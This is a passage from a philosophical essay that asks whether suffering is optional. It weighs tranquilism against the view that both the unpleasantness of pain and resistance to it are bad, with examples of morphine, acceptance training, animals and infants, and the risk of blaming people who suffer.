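An example of Bain's challenges the claim about pain. Someone in agony howls "I want the pain to stop". Morphine that removes the unpleasantness but leaves the sensation gives her what she wanted, while a drug that replaces the pain with an equally unpleasant itch does not. A third drug might leave the agony feeling exactly as bad but remove her wish for it to stop. According to tranquilism, this drug is as good for her as the morphine, but it doesn't give her the relief she asked for.

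Gloor would answer that a craving doesn't need to be satisfied, only to go away. He describes someone at work who longs for the beach, gets into an enjoyable conversation with a colleague, and forgets the beach. Not being there is then no problem for anyone. That is true, but the conversation replaces an unpleasant longing with something pleasant, while the imagined drug leaves the agony in place.

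### Whether both are bad

Swenson argues that philosophers have defined pain too narrowly. He thinks pain, in the sense that matters for ethics, includes a person's reactions to the sensation: dislike, fear, anger, helplessness and the urge to escape. Each can make the pain worse. For instance, after a serious accident, morphine may relieve a woman's dislike of the sensation but not her fear of dying.

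A burn patient might rate both the unpleasantness of the burning and her resistance to it at 8 out of 10. The table shows what different treatments would achieve if each affected only one rating.

| Treatment | Unpleasantness | Resistance | If only unpleasantness is bad | If only resistance is bad | If both are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A painkiller | 4 | 8 | Better | No better | Better |
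| Some training in acceptance | 8 | 4 | No better | Better | Better |
| Complete acceptance | 8 | 0 | No better | Nothing bad is left | Better, but still bad |

A hedonist can say that training would leave the patient better off, because struggling against pain usually feels bad too, and a hedonist can count that as a second bad feeling. The view that unpleasant experience and resistance are both bad differs from hedonism only if resistance, or something that comes with it, is bad beyond how it feels.

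Swenson thinks intense pain does have a second evil of this kind, because it takes away people's control over themselves. In his example, your hand is in a pot of water that is slowly coming to the boil, and your child will die if you take your hand out too soon. You feel your hand being drawn towards the surface, and you catch yourself making excuses for letting the child die. Your body and your thoughts seem to have turned against you. People also lose control when music or an orgasm overwhelms them, but they don't experience that as an invasion.

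If acceptance lets someone in severe pain keep control of her thoughts, it does more than spare her a bad feeling. But resisting can also be the right thing to do. In Swenson's example, the parent has to resist the urge to withdraw the hand, which is different from refusing to accept the pain.

If two patients had burns that felt equally bad, but one was frantic and the other at peace, most people would give a single dose of morphine to the frantic one. They evidently think resistance makes things worse. But if there were a second dose, almost everyone would give it to the peaceful patient. She would presumably take it, since jbkjr says that people without aversion still prefer pleasure to pain. The more natural explanation is that she prefers relief because the burning feels terrible, though Gloor could say that the second dose respects her preference without improving her experience.

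It would therefore be a mistake to ignore either the unpleasantness or the desire, but nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. *Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites* and the discussion below it suggest that if suffering consists of both, it has two intensities, and that a further rule would be needed to combine them into a single measure of how bad it is.

### Whether pain relief is only palliative

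Even if only resistance is bad, relieving pain can be the best way to reduce it, because it removes what the person is resisting. jbkjr calls pain relief "merely palliative", which would make training the mind the cure, but agrees that most people who suffer in extreme pain would suffer noticeably less if someone relieved the pain.

Pain relief also works much faster than training. Beginners in laboratory studies got some relief after a few days, which is too slow for someone with a kidney stone.

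The advantage of training is that it could help with every later pain, including pain that drugs don't relieve. This matters a lot to someone who expects thirty years of back pain. But one reader worried that the people with the most to gain have the least time to meditate, and compared meditation to exercising more and going to bed on time, which help but are hard to keep up. People with an hour to spare each day often have less suffering to relieve, and may reasonably prefer to use the time for something else.

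If accepted pain is still bad, training in acceptance is not a complete cure even for someone who masters it, and a hospital that taught it would have just as much reason to stock morphine.

### Animals and infants

Nobody can teach a hen or a newborn baby to accept pain, and it is uncertain whether either can have desires about its own experiences. If only unpleasantness is bad, this uncertainty doesn't matter, and the case for helping them depends on how bad they feel. If resistance matters too, the case also depends on how much they resist.

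Babies and animals may resist pain more than adults do. An older child can learn to sit still for an injection because she knows it will soon be over and will do her good, but a baby doesn't know this. Gloor attributes cravings to a primitive system that pushes for immediate relief, so they don't require reflection. Swenson quotes Elaine Scarry's description of a young child or an animal in sudden pain "fleeing from its own body." If this reaction is typical, even tranquilism implies that babies and animals have a stronger claim to relief than adults whose pain is equally unpleasant.

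One of jbkjr's readers thought that animals might resist less. The reader attributed suffering to thoughts such as "I don't know how much longer I can take this", which a chicken may be unable to have. jbkjr answered that an animal can be averse to a sensation without telling itself a story about it. That seems right. Also, because a hen lacks foresight, she can't look forward to relief any more than she can dread tomorrow.

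If babies and animals don't resist pain at all, tranquilism implies that their pain isn't bad for them. Operating on a baby without an anaesthetic would then be no worse for her, as an experience, than letting her sleep. This is very hard to believe, and it is one of the best reasons to think that unresisted pain is bad. We can't appeal to a baby's considered preferences to explain why she should have the anaesthetic. Even the reader who doubted that animals suffer thought that people should cause them as little pain as possible.

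Perhaps no creature feels bodily pain in this way. *Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites* notes that drugs that suppress dopamine can make people want cocaine less without making them enjoy it less. But researchers may not be able to separate the unpleasantness of physical pain from its pull on attention, in humans or other animals, though the question is still open. This pull isn't the same as resistance, but it is part of what makes pain hard to ignore.

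jbkjr concedes that ending factory farming is still the best way to reduce chickens' suffering, since chickens can't meditate. Preventing pain is the only treatment for them, and calling it palliative is no reason to do less of it. Another reader made a similar point about everyone who isn't enlightened, arguing that their suffering is, on average, roughly proportional to their pain. If so, people who want to reduce suffering can usually use the amount of pain as a guide.

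### Whether the saying blames people who suffer

Calling suffering optional can sound like saying that anyone who suffers has chosen to. One reader who broadly agreed with jbkjr did draw this conclusion, describing suffering as something a person "choses to do for some reason", perhaps to have an excuse to stop exercising. That may occasionally be true of exercise, but it would be cruel to say to someone with cancer.

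Defenders of the saying can reply that being able to learn something doesn't make a person responsible for not having learned it. Most people who can't swim could have learned to, but we don't say they choose to drown. The theory behind the saying also gives a reason not to blame anyone, because Gloor describes cravings as involuntary and Young says that people have no control over unconscious resistance. jbkjr's own point is the hopeful one that people who suffer now needn't always suffer.

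This reply answers the charge against the theory, but the slogan is harder to defend. A patient who hears that her suffering is optional may reasonably think she can simply choose not to suffer. If she then tries to accept her pain and can't, she may also feel bad about failing.

A woman who tells herself that she can learn to fight her pain less may find the thought encouraging. But when an employer or a tired relative says it to her, it can be a way of asking her to need less help. Doctors give morphine to skiers who broke their legs by being reckless, and even if she could have trained for years and didn't bother, that would be no reason to withhold relief from her either.
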